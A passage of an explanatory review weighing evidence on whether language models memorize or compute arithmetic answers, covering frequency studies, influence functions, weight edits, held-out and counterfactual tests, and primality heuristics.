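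In this case, greater frequency is associated with a shared structure that covers many facts, although the model still has to store the facts. If something similar happens with numbers, the model might rely least on separately stored answers for the most frequent ones. No one has tested this, and the thresholds for facts do not carry over to arithmetic.

### How to separate the explanations

The most direct way to separate frequency from difficulty is to compare numbers that are equally hard to calculate with but differ in frequency. For example, the year 1984 should be far more common in ordinary text than 2984, but multiplying either by 3 takes the same steps until the leading digit (the products are 5,952 and 8,952). If a model does much better with the more common number in many such pairs, difficulty is not a good explanation.

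Both numbers also have to split into tokens in the same way, or frequency could affect accuracy through the tokenizer.

The time-conversion tests of Razeghi and colleagues contain natural matched pairs. Converting hours to minutes or minutes to seconds means multiplying by 60, so 24 hours and 24 minutes require the same calculation, though "24 hours" is surely the more common phrase. If accuracy for the same number changed with the frequency of the phrase, neither the difficulty of the multiplication nor the embedding of 24 could easily explain the change. With sixteen examples, GPT-J-6B answered 58.4% of the minutes-to-seconds questions correctly and 42.8% of the hours-to-minutes questions, but these published averages don't show whether phrase frequency affects accuracy, because the two sets contain different numbers.

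The same tests are a weak check on whether the model recalls its answers. If it were repeating memorized conversions, its accuracy should correlate most strongly with how often the number, its unit and the answer occur together. Including the answer in the count widened the accuracy gap between frequent and rare cases for ordinary multiplication, but often narrowed it for time conversions. With sixteen examples, the gap for minutes to seconds fell from 82.7 points when counting only the number and unit to 48.5 when the answer was included. For hours to minutes, it fell from 80.1 to 62.5 points. However, many of these three-part combinations must be rare, which makes their frequency ranking unreliable.

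A regression could use all the questions at once instead of a few matched pairs. It would estimate how the chance of a correct answer, $p$, depends on several factors together:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1\log f_{\text{number}}+\beta_2\log f_{\text{problem}}+\beta_3 d+\beta_4 e$$

Here $f_{\text{number}}$ is the frequency of the first number, and $f_{\text{problem}}$ is how often both numbers and the answer occur close together. Difficulty, $d$, would in practice be several measures, such as the size of the numbers, their last digits and the number of carries. The term $e$ is a decoder's error in recovering the number from its embedding. Each coefficient $\beta$ gives the effect of one factor when the others stay the same.

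If difficulty explains the frequency effect, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ should fall to about zero once the regression includes $d$. If rare numbers have blurred embeddings, adding $e$ should shrink $\beta_1$. If the model recalls answers, $\beta_2$ should stay clearly positive, because a stored answer belongs to a particular problem and not just to a familiar number.

The data from the 2022 study would probably be too limited for this regression. Among its first numbers, the small ones are also frequent, so the regression could hardly separate size from frequency. Any difficulty that $d$ failed to capture would look like an effect of frequency. Three- and four-digit numbers would help, since their size and frequency are less closely linked.

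An even better test would compare two models trained on corpora in which the same numbers have different frequencies. Comparing the models' answers for the same number would hold the number's size, last digit and divisors constant. No one appears to have published either kind of analysis for arithmetic.

### Tracing answers back to training documents

Another approach is to ask which training documents contributed to a particular answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Ideally, they would have removed one document from the training data, retrained the model and measured how its answer changed. This is the comparison behind Feldman's definition of memorization, and it is just as impractical for a large model. Influence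 functions estimate the result without retraining:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(x)=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^{\top}\,\mathbf{H}^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x,\theta^*)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor is the direction in which training on document $x$ pushes the model's weights, $\theta$. The matrix $\mathbf{H}$ describes how sharply the training error rises when the weights move in each direction, and multiplying by its inverse gives an estimate of how far the weights would move. The first factor measures how that movement would change $f$, which here reflects the probability of the model's answer. A high positive score means the document made the answer more likely. For models of this size, $\mathbf{H}$ is too large to compute exactly, so Ruis and colleagues used an approximation.

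Even with the approximation, ranking a whole pretraining corpus for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining. The researchers therefore sampled 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens, and ranked them for 80 questions per model. Half the questions were factual, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The rest required mathematics, and the models wrote out their steps. Both models calculated the slope of a line between two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one also solved linear equations.

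The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though Ruis and colleagues also counted cases in which separate documents contained the individual steps. A search of part of the sample found answers to steps in 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but the documents containing them did not rank among the top 500.

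The influential documents for mathematical questions tended to show a method. For slope questions, text or code explaining how to calculate a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. Documents that were influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for others with different numbers. There was mostly no such correlation between factual questions, and little between control questions that resembled the mathematical ones but required no calculation.

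The missing answers are weaker evidence against recall than they may seem. Influence scores, like Feldman's definition, can miss a fact like 7 − 4 = 3, because it must occur in so many documents that no single one matters much. The scores also cover the entire text of a worked answer, and most of its words are not results, so a document could rank highly because it resembles the layout of the steps. Ruis and colleagues think that some of the correlation between questions comes from formatting.

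The correlation is harder to explain by recall. If the models were looking up separate products and differences, the documents that helped with one question should help little with another question that has different numbers. The results suggest that the models had learned something about the method from many documents, though they may still have recalled the results of individual steps.

Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their sample of 2.5 billion tokens could have missed rare documents that the models relied on heavily. They consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, partly because the highly ranked documents were so clearly relevant. They also ignored the influence of later instruction tuning and used only problem types that the models solved at least 80% of the time. Their results apply more to worked answers to easy problems than to GPT-J-6B's single-pass multiplications,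 most of which were wrong.

### Removing memorized text from a model's weights

Merullo and colleagues took a different approach and edited the weights of OLMo-2 7B to remove memorized text. Their edit relies on curvature, which describes how quickly the prediction error rises when the weights change in a given direction. A memorized passage has high curvature in a few directions, because small changes in those directions disrupt the model's recitation. These directions differ between passages, so their curvature is close to zero when averaged over many texts, while directions that many texts rely on still have high curvature.

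The edit works as follows:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. At selected weight matrices, record the incoming signals and the gradients, which show how changes in the matrix's output would affect the prediction error.
2. Find the main directions of variation in the incoming signals and in the gradients. Each direction comes with a value for its strength.
3. Rewrite the weight matrix as a sum of components, each of which links one incoming direction to one outgoing direction.
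4. Multiply the strengths of the two directions to estimate the component's average curvature.
5. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, set the rest to zero and rebuild the matrix.

Merullo and colleagues edited two matrices in each of three late layers (23 to 25). They compared the result with Balanced Subnet, an earlier method that uses a list of memorized passages to learn which weights to switch off. The table gives scores in percent.

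| Test | Original | Curvature edit | Balanced Subnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized web passages, repeated word for word | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Memorized historical quotations, repeated word for word | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| School-level word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Arithmetic with several steps | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Advanced mathematics questions | 23.4 | 15.8 | 22.6 |
| Advanced computer science questions | 26.1 | 26.3 | 25.1 |
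| Trivia questions without a source text | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia questions with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

In Merullo and colleagues' groupings of tests, the edited model kept 74 to 86% of its original score when it had to recall facts from its weights, and 93 to 99% when a source text supplied them. It kept the least, 66 to 74%, on arithmetic-heavy tests.

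Both methods nearly eliminated recitation of the web passages, but Balanced Subnet did much less damage to arithmetic. A model can evidently lose many memorized passages and still calculate about as well as before, which complicates the conclusion that arithmetic depends on memory even more than factual knowledge does. But Balanced Subnet left 60% of the quotations intact, so it may have missed stored sums that were not on its list.

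The method also does not rule out Merullo and colleagues' other suggestion, that exact calculation needs narrow, specialized parts of the weights. Few texts use the components with low average curvature, but such a component need not contain a memorized answer. Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about why some tasks are more sensitive than others, and that the low-curvature directions might even contain a precise and sophisticated mechanism.

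For facts, the edit barely changed accuracy on the most common kinds, such as a country's largest city, but on the least common, such as a company's chief executive, accuracy fell by 78% relative to the original model. If the model stores sums in the same way as facts, the edit should reduce accuracy more on sums with rare numbers than on equally difficult sums with frequent ones. The published arithmetic scores aren't broken down by number, so they can't be used to test this.

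### Arithmetic by many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe more specifically what such narrow components might do. They studied single-pass arithmetic in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The frequency studies also tested GPT-J and Pythia models.

To find the parts of a model that matter for arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues gave it a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced the output of one component with what that component had produced for another problem, such as 21 + 17. If this made 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the component was important. In Llama 3 8B, the components that they identified reproduced 96% of the full model's performance on problems it could solve. The answer emerged in the second half of the model's layers, where about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce it. (A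 neuron here is a single value inside a layer, which can be more or less active.)

They then recorded how active each of these neurons was for every pair of numbers. Most of the important neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it made all the answers in that range slightly more likely. Others responded when a number was even or fell within a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the most important neurons to patterns of this kind, and they call the collection a "bag of heuristics". If the model had stored a table of answers, one might expect neurons that respond to single problems, and if it had learned the method taught in school, some neurons should keep track of carried digits.

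Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results from 155 to 165. Each of these surface rules leaves several candidates, but only 158 satisfies all three. In the model, each rule adds a little to the score of every answer that fits it, rather than the rules eliminating candidates one after another. The model then gives the answer with the highest total score.

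To test whether the rules produce the answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that belonged to one type of rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model still got most answers right because several other rules supported each one. Switching off the neurons for many of the rules that applied to a problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for unrelated rules.

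In this account, the process differs from recall because one rule serves many problems and a combination of rules can give an answer that the corpus never contained. It is also not a general procedure, since a rule about results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a result of 15,800. Nikankin and colleagues place it between the two and describe the individual rules as memorized.

Under this account, frequency could also matter even if the model stores no answers. The problems Llama 3 8B got wrong had more applicable rules on average than the ones it solved, but together those rules promoted the correct answer less strongly. Some neurons failed to respond to problems that fitted their pattern. More practice with a number might make the relevant neurons respond more reliably, and the rules do develop gradually. In Pythia-6.9B, they were already responsible for most of the model's arithmetic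 at step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good performance, and they kept changing until the end of training. But Nikankin and colleagues did not compare the rules with the frequency of the numbers, so this link is a hypothesis.

Narrow rules would also fit the results of the curvature edit. A neuron that matters only for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 contributes to very few texts, so its average curvature should be low. Removing it would damage arithmetic even if the model had stored no complete answers. But the two studies examined different models, and no one appears to have checked whether the edit removes these neurons.

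Some of the apparent simplicity may come from the method. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule themselves, and assigned a neuron to a type if the problems that activated it overlapped enough with those the rule predicted. They also used only problems whose numbers and answers each fit into one token, such as those up to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B. They note that a model that processes one digit at a time may work differently. The subtitle of *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes language models as solving mathematics "digit by digit". Both descriptions could be true, because a rule about the last digit of a result concerns only one digit.

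*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) also found useful pieces of arithmetic without a general procedure, in a small model: a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights and extra training on arithmetic. The last digits of the two numbers in an addition could be read from the model's internal state, but the last digit of their sum was almost absent. Improving this representation did not stop the model's accuracy from collapsing on additions with more digits than it had trained on. The collapse alone does not show whether the model failed to represent the longer numbers or to apply the procedure to them, since longer additions require both.

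## What happens when the exact problem was never in the training text?

A model can't have memorized the answer to a problem that never appeared in its training text, so a correct answer is stronger evidence against recall than a comparison of more and less frequent numbers. To set up such a test, researchers can search a corpus for the problem, withhold problems from training, or change a familiar calculation into one that people rarely write down.

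### Searching the corpus for the problem

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes the best-known example, in which OpenAI searched GPT-3's training text for 2,000 random three-digit additions and 2,000 subtractions. It found 17 of the additions (0.8%) and 2 of the subtractions (0.1%).

With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 80.2% of these addition problems right. Even if it had recalled all 17 matching problems, they would be only about 1% of its roughly 1,600 correct answers. It did better on subtraction, at 94.2%, although the search found fewer of those problems. If stored copies explained the accuracy, it should have done worse on subtraction than on addition.

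The search did not cover two-digit additions, all of which GPT-3 got right. There are a million ordered pairs of numbers below 1,000, and if the 2,000 test problems were typical, the corpus contained additions for about 8,500 of them in the forms that OpenAI searched for. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100, and small numbers are more common in text, so the corpus may have contained many of the two-digit additions. GPT-3 could therefore have recalled the answers to the problems on which it did best.

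GPT-3's accuracy fell to about 25% with four digits and to 9 or 10% with five. There are 100 million pairs of numbers below 10,000, so memorized problems are unlikely to explain even the 25%. But the fall is too steep for a procedure with a fixed chance of error in each digit. With such a procedure, GPT-3's 80.2% accuracy on three digits would mean about 93% per digit, and so about 75% on four digits.

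OpenAI also noticed that GPT-3 often forgot to carry a 1, and took this as a sign that the model was attempting the calculation instead of looking answers up in a table. Adding 248 and 176 without carrying gives 314 instead of 424. A model that had memorized the whole problem would be unlikely to make that mistake, but a model could make it by recalling the one-digit sums 8 + 6, 4 + 7 and 2 + 1 and writing down their last digits. The error is therefore evidence that GPT-3 wasn't recalling answers to whole problems, but it doesn't show that the model had learned the complete procedure for addition.

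A search for exact strings can also miss recall from a similar problem. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that GPT-3 could solve 12345678 + 87654321, which is well known because the answer is 99999999. When the researchers dropped the last digit of the second number, GPT-3 still answered 99999999 instead of 21111110. They guess that the model had memorized the familiar sum. This is only one example, and the recall is visible only because the answer is wrong. If the training text contains 176 + 248 and the test problem is 248 + 176, recalling the similar problem gives the right answer.

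Razeghi and colleagues' frequency results suggest that simpler statistics could also help when the complete problem is absent. A model could find an answer more likely if it often appears near a number in the problem in the training text, but this association seems too weak to let the model pick the right three-digit number from hundreds of candidates 80% of the time.

### Withholding problems during training

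A search of the training text can miss problems in unexpected formats. Researchers who train their own model can instead choose its training problems. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, trained a model with only 701,000 weights to add and multiply numbers from 0 to 127, written in binary. For each operation, they trained the model on a random 12,288 of the 16,384 ordered pairs of these numbers and withheld the other 4,096.

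The model learned addition in fewer than 50 passes through the training set and multiplication in about 250. It did almost as well on the withheld problems as on the training problems. By the end of training, its average error on the withheld problems was 0 for addition and 1.3 for multiplication.

Maltoni and Ferrara then trained the model on the addition problems again, but with a random eight-digit binary string as the answer to each. These answers follow no rule, so the model could only memorize them. After 1,000 epochs, it reproduced 87.8% of the training answers, and its accuracy on the withheld problems had not improved. Memorizing this set of problems was evidently much slower than learning to add.

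Because the split was random, many withheld problems had similar problems in the training set. If 24 + 18 was withheld, there was about a 75% chance that 18 + 24 was in the training set. A model that memorized answers and ignored the order of the numbers could therefore get about three quarters of the withheld additions right. This shortcut does not explain how the model got nearly all of them right.

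The model could also have estimated an answer from neighbouring problems. Maltoni and Ferrara chose binary numbers partly to make this harder. The answers to 1 + 126 and 1 + 127 differ by only 1, but in binary they are 01111111 and 10000000, which differ in every digit, so copying most of the digits from a neighbouring answer would fail.

Their explanation is that the model converts each string of digits into an internal value, calculates with those values, and converts the result back into digits. Such a model can still depend on having seen values on all sides of the new problem. Withholding problems at random does not test whether it could handle a range of numbers missing from its training, or longer numbers, because every number in the main experiment had seven binary digits.

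### Memorizing first and computing later

A model's result on withheld problems can depend on when during training researchers test it. In grokking, a small model gets its training problems right long before it can solve new ones. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, studied this with modular division, which treats numbers as equal if they leave the same remainder when divided by a prime $p$. With $p = 7$, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 is 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.

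They trained two-layer models of many sizes on half of the possible problems and recorded how long each took to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. They also trained models of the same sizes on equally large sets with random answers, and recorded how long they took to memorize 99% of those. The memorization time, in epochs, closely followed a simple formula:

$$T_{\text{mem}}\approx 12.07\,e^{11.11f},\qquad f=\frac{n\log_2 V}{CP}$$

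The fraction $f$ compares the information in the training answers with the model's capacity. Each of the $n$ training answers takes $\log_2 V$ bits to store, where $V$ is the number of symbols the model can output. Song and Ye estimate that each of the model's $P$ weights can hold $C = 0.785$ bits. For $p = 113$, the training set has 6,328 problems, whose answers take about 43,000 bits to memorize. By the formula, a model with 110,000 weights would need about 3,100 epochs to memorize random answers to these problems, while a model with 550,000 weights would need about 37.

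Song and Ye found that the smallest models learned neither the training problems nor the withheld ones. Somewhat larger models learned both at about the same time, even when they had more than enough capacity to memorize the training set. The largest models memorized the training answers first and solved the withheld problems later. Models began to memorize first at roughly the size where memorizing random answers became as fast as learning to divide.

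Larger primes mean more problems to memorize. Song and Ye predicted from their measurements on smaller primes that no model size would consistently memorize first for primes above about 168. For 197 and 199, they found no size at which all ten training runs memorized first.

These results make a failed held-out test harder to interpret, because a model that solves only its training problems may be relying on recall now but still learn the procedure with more training. The results also suggest that spare capacity alone does not make a model memorize, since some models with plenty of it learned the general solution without first relying purely on recall.

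### Planting a wrong answer

Even when a model solves withheld problems, it may have recalled the answers to the ones it trained on. A correct sum is the same whether the model recalled or computed it, so Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, made the memorized answer different from the correct one.

Researchers trained models to add four numbers between 1 and 999. Whenever one of ten chosen pairs of numbers came third and fourth in a problem, the training answer was a meaningless code instead of the sum. For example, 91 and 497 were one such pair, so the training answer to 21 + 285 + 91 + 497 was a code instead of 894. The researchers then tested the models on new problems that ended with one of these pairs but began with other numbers. They counted the code as memorization and the correct sum as generalization.

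The researchers trained a GPT-2 model from scratch and fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a pretrained model, saving versions that sometimes answered with the code and sometimes with the sum. Swapping the first two numbers sometimes changed a model's answer from the code to the sum, even though the swap affected neither the sum nor the special pair. The researchers used such cases to find neurons whose activity differed between the two kinds of answer.

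Adjusting these neurons often changed the answer. In GPT-2, the adjustment changed the answer from the code to the correct sum in 70.3% of cases, and the reverse adjustment changed it from a sum to the code in 67.6%. For Llama 3.2, the figures were 92.3% and 66.7%.

The test makes the source of an answer unusually clear, but only when the memorized answer conflicts with arithmetic. When a model has stored the correct sum, recall and computation give the same output. The test problems were also new, so a model that gave the planted code was applying a learned rule to give it when a problem ends with 91 and 497, which is not quite the same as recalling a problem. The experiment shows that one model can contain two competing responses to the same numbers, but not that ordinary models have a similar switch between stored and calculated sums.

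### Can small models stand in for large ones?

Maltoni and Ferrara's model used a vocabulary of five symbols, did one operation at a time, and repeated each training problem at least dozens of times. A large model learns arithmetic from examples scattered through a huge amount of unrelated text, some of which contains mistakes. It has far more capacity to store answers, but it also has far more material to store. Formulas fitted to two-layer models are a poor basis for predicting whether a large model will memorize or compute.

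The small model also wrote its numbers with the lowest digit first, so it could handle each carry before writing the next digit. This made training much faster. Ni finds that changes of this kind, such as adding special embeddings that mark each digit's place in a number, can greatly improve models trained from scratch but often can't be applied to pretrained models. Maltoni and Ferrara mention an earlier study in which pretrained GPT-2 models struggled to learn two-digit decimal multiplication, and suggest that their own model may have succeeded because their setup was simpler.

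It is also harder to withhold problems from a pretrained model, because its corpus probably already contains the simplest sums. The toolkit described in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* avoids this by changing the answers. It fine-tunes pretrained models on one-digit additions with a new rule, such as adding 18 to every sum, and withholds 24 of the 81 problems.

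A model that already adds correctly could follow this rule by adding a constant, so the toolkit also has a rule that depends on the order of the numbers. The rule adds 18 to the sum of 5 + 3, giving 26, because the first number is larger, but adds only 9 to the sum of 3 + 5, giving 17. A comparison model trains on the same answers shuffled among the problems. If the model trained on the unshuffled answers does much better on the withheld problems, it must have learned something about the rule. The manual describes the method but reports no results.

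### Making a familiar calculation unfamiliar

Another way to test a finished model is to keep the steps of a common calculation but change its numbers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to apply two formulas:

$$f(x)=\tfrac{9}{5}x+32\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x)=\tfrac{7}{5}x+31$$

The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so text for international readers often gives $x$ and $f(x)$ side by side. The second formula has no special use. GPT-4 got 33% of answers right with the temperature formula and none with the other. For an input of 328, it correctly gave 622.4 with the first formula but gave 457.6 instead of 490.2 with the second.

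The two formulas give different outputs for the same inputs, which could have affected the comparison because language models tend to favour answers that are common in text. In another of the study's tests, GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 when there were 29, and 30 is the more common number. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which both formulas had the same correct outputs and the inputs differed. For example, 15 in the temperature formula and 20 in the other both give 59. GPT-4 scored 44% with the temperature formula and again 0% with the other, while GPT-3.5 scored 60% and 1%. The difference can't be due to one formula having more common answers.

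A procedure that could multiply by any simple fraction and add any two-digit number should have worked at least sometimes with the second formula. GPT-4 evidently had something specific to temperature conversion, which could have been a list of stored temperatures or a well-practised procedure for that formula. The procedure may have used a shortcut, since multiplying by 9/5 is the same as doubling a number and subtracting a tenth of the result. The test does not show whether the model recalled the individual answers or computed them.

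In the same study, GPT-4 correctly put 80% of word lists in alphabetical order, but only 32% in reverse alphabetical order, which people mention about 150 times less often. For lists of numbers, people mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%. Reversing an order does not seem to be a problem when both directions are common. These results are from 2023, and OpenAI's later o1 model was sensitive to how common a task was only on harder examples.

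### Addition in other number bases

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues made a larger change by asking models to add in unfamiliar number bases. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten, so 46 + 35 is 82 rather than 81. The procedure for adding columns is the same as in base 10, but many one-digit sums are different.

They gave four models 1,000 two-digit additions in each base. They also checked whether the models understood the instructions by asking what number comes after a given one, which shows whether a model carries at the right point. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent.

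| Base | Next number | Two-digit sums | Two-digit sums, step by step | Four-digit sums, step by step | Two-digit sums, 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 24.0 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 90.0 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 14.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 83.4 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 91.0 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 8.9 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 100.0 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 9.1 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 usually understood what base 9 meant but got fewer than a quarter of the sums right. The other three models scored below 7% in base 9 and above 98% in base 10. But they also did worse on the question about the next number, so some of their errors may come from misunderstanding the base.

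GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rare. Similarity to base 10 can't explain this, because 9 and 11 are the closest to it. Difficulty is also a less convincing explanation than how common the bases are, although base 11 needs an extra digit symbol and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average.

A single worked example raised GPT-4's step-by-step accuracy in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3%, and sixteen brought it to between 87% and 89% in the three other unfamiliar bases. Much of the original gap therefore reflects difficulty applying an ability without help rather than a complete lack of it.

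Accuracy in base 10 fell slowly as the numbers got longer. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of memorization, because longer problems should be no harder for a model that had stored the answers. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have stored most of their sums. A better-practised procedure would also lose accuracy more slowly.

Failure in base 9 is weak evidence that a model recalls its base-10 answers. A pocket calculator that works only in base 10 can't add in base 9 either, yet it computes every sum. The base-9 test measures how far an ability extends beyond its usual setting. But the rare formula in McCoy and colleagues' test uses ordinary decimal arithmetic, so GPT-4's failure there is harder to dismiss in this way.

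### Longer numbers

Researchers can use long numbers to rule out stored problems without searching the corpus. There are about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than the number of words in any training corpus, so a randomly chosen pair is almost certainly new. A model that adds many such pairs correctly can't be recalling whole problems, and is very unlikely to be guessing. It may still recall the sums of small groups of digits and combine them, as people do on paper.

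The leading models that Kreitner and colleagues tested in 2025 pass this test for addition, provided that the commercial ones did not use a calculator.

Failure on long numbers is harder to interpret. Ni lists poor performance on numbers longer than those in training as one of four main types of numerical error, and attributes it to procedures that don't extend to longer inputs. But in Ni's own tests, high thinking almost eliminated Gemini 3's drop in accuracy on longer numbers. If the model had only lacked stored answers to the longer problems, more thinking should have helped only if it could work them out.

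When researchers test commercial models on "longer" numbers, they usually mean longer than those in a standard test, because outsiders don't know the longest numbers in the training data. Even so, a correct answer to a long, random addition is good evidence of computation. Correctly saying whether a long number is prime is much weaker evidence, because there are only two possible answers.

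## How can a model answer a primality question without testing any divisor?

A whole number greater than 1 is composite if it is the product of two smaller whole numbers, and prime otherwise. A model can often answer a primality question correctly without dividing. It might have memorized the number from a published list, apply a surface rule such as checking the last digit, or give the same answer every time.

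### Trial division

The simplest way to compute the answer is trial division, which means dividing the number by every prime up to its square root. Larger primes don't need to be tested, because two factors that were both larger than the square root would have a product larger than the number.

The square root of 19,997 is about 141, and there are 34 primes up to 141, from 2 to 139:

- 2 and 5 fail because the number ends in 7.
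- 3 fails because the digits add up to 35, which is not a multiple of 3.
- 7 fails because 7 × 2,856 is 19,992, which leaves a remainder of 5.
- 11 leaves 10, 13 leaves 3, and so on up to 139, which leaves 120.

None of the 34 primes divides 19,997 evenly, so it is prime.

Composites usually take less work than primes, because trial division can stop at the first divisor. For 19,999, that is 7, the fourth prime. But 19,939 is a hard composite, meaning one with no small factor. It equals 127 × 157, so trial division doesn't find a divisor until the 31st prime.

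### How far a constant guess or a surface rule goes

Primes become rarer as numbers get larger. By the prime number theorem, the share of integers near $n$ that are prime is about $1/\ln n$:

$$\frac{1}{\ln 10{,}000}\approx\frac{1}{9.21}\approx 10.9\%$$

A model that always answers "composite" is right about 89.1% of the time for numbers near 10,000, although it gets every prime wrong. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on primes and composites, is 50%.

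A better rule is to answer "prime" unless the number is divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The share of integers that pass this test is:

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{3}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{5}\right)=\tfrac{8}{30}\approx 26.7\%$$

The rule's accuracy near 10,000 follows in four steps:

1. Every prime above 5 passes, so the rule gets all the primes right. They make up 10.9 of the 26.7 points.
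2. The other 15.8 points are composites that pass by mistake. These are the only errors, so accuracy is 100 − 15.8 = 84.2%.
3. The rule correctly rejects the remaining 73.3% of integers. Composites make up 89.1% of integers, so its accuracy on composites is 73.3 / 89.1 = 82.3%.
4. Balanced accuracy is the average of 100% and 82.3%, or 91.1%.

The same calculation works for other rules. The figures are percentages for integers near 10,000, and "hard composites" are composites with no prime factor below 13.

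| Rule | All integers | Primes | Composites | Balanced accuracy | Hard composites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "composite" | 89.1 | 0 | 100 | 50.0 | 100 |
| Always "prime" | 10.9 | 100 | 0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| "Prime" unless divisible by 2 or 5 | 70.9 | 100 | 67.3 | 83.7 | 0 |
| "Prime" unless divisible by 2, 3 or 5 | 84.2 | 100 | 82.3 | 91.1 | 0 |
| "Prime" unless divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11 | 90.1 | 100 | 88.9 | 94.4 | 0 |

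On all integers, always answering "composite" is more accurate than the rule based on 2, 3 and 5, and a surface rule has to include 7 and 11 as well to do better. Balanced accuracy ranks the two more sensibly, but the rule still scores 91% despite getting every hard composite (one with no factor of 2, 3 or 5) wrong. Near 10,000, hard composites are more common than primes, so the rule's "prime" answers are right only about 41% of the time.

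### How far published lists go

The first 1,000 primes end at 7,919 and the first 10,000 at 104,729. The longer list includes every five-digit prime, such as 19,997, the 2,262nd prime.

A model that has memorized every prime in a range can also recognize the composites there, because they are not on the list. The next prime after 19,937 is 19,949, so the model can answer that 19,939 is composite without knowing that 127 divides it. This makes a composite with no small factors as easy for the model to recognize as an even number.

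A number's absence from the primes a model has memorized is a reliable sign that it is composite only if the model has stored every prime in the range. Suppose the model has stored nine tenths of them and answers "composite" for everything else. It would get all the composites right and miss a tenth of the primes, for a balanced accuracy of 95%. A surface rule instead accepts every prime but also labels the hard composites as prime.

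Large language models probably have enough capacity to memorize a long list of primes. A yes-or-no label for every number up to 104,729 takes at most 104,729 bits. At the 0.785 bits per weight that Song and Ye estimated for their small models, storing those labels would take about 133,000 weights, and large language models have billions. Whether a model has learned the list also depends on how often its training text repeats each part. Short lists are presumably more common than long ones, so recall should weaken gradually as the primes get larger.

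A model may not even need a memorized list of primes. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) describes a classifier that separated primes from composites without doing arithmetic on them. It used how closely each number was associated on the web with the words "composite", "number", "orange", "prime" and "record". After training on 21 primes and 22 composites, it reportedly classified 18 of 19 new numbers correctly, with 110 as the only error. But the published results count 91 as a prime, and 91 is 7 × 13, so the correct score was 17 of 19. A language model learns from similar text and could pick up the same association between a number and the word "prime".

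### Could a single pass compute the answer?

Chat models often begin their answer to a primality question with "yes" or "no", before writing any working. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) argues that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can't reliably answer such questions correctly in one step. If so, a correct one-step answer would have to come from recall, a surface rule or luck.

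Zhang and colleagues rely on a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that, in a single step, a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>. Roughly, these are problems that many simple processors working in parallel can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input. Every problem in TC<sup>0</sup> is also in L, the class of problems a computer can solve with very little memory. There is a fast method for testing primality, but it is not known to run with so little memory. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, if standard conjectures are true, primality is outside TC<sup>0</sup> and too sequential for a single step.

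This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because no one has proved that primality is outside L. Such a proof would settle an open question by showing that L is smaller than P, the class of problems with fast solutions. Zhang and colleagues also explain what membership in L would mean in terms of factoring, which is a different problem because a test can show that a number is composite without finding any of its factors.

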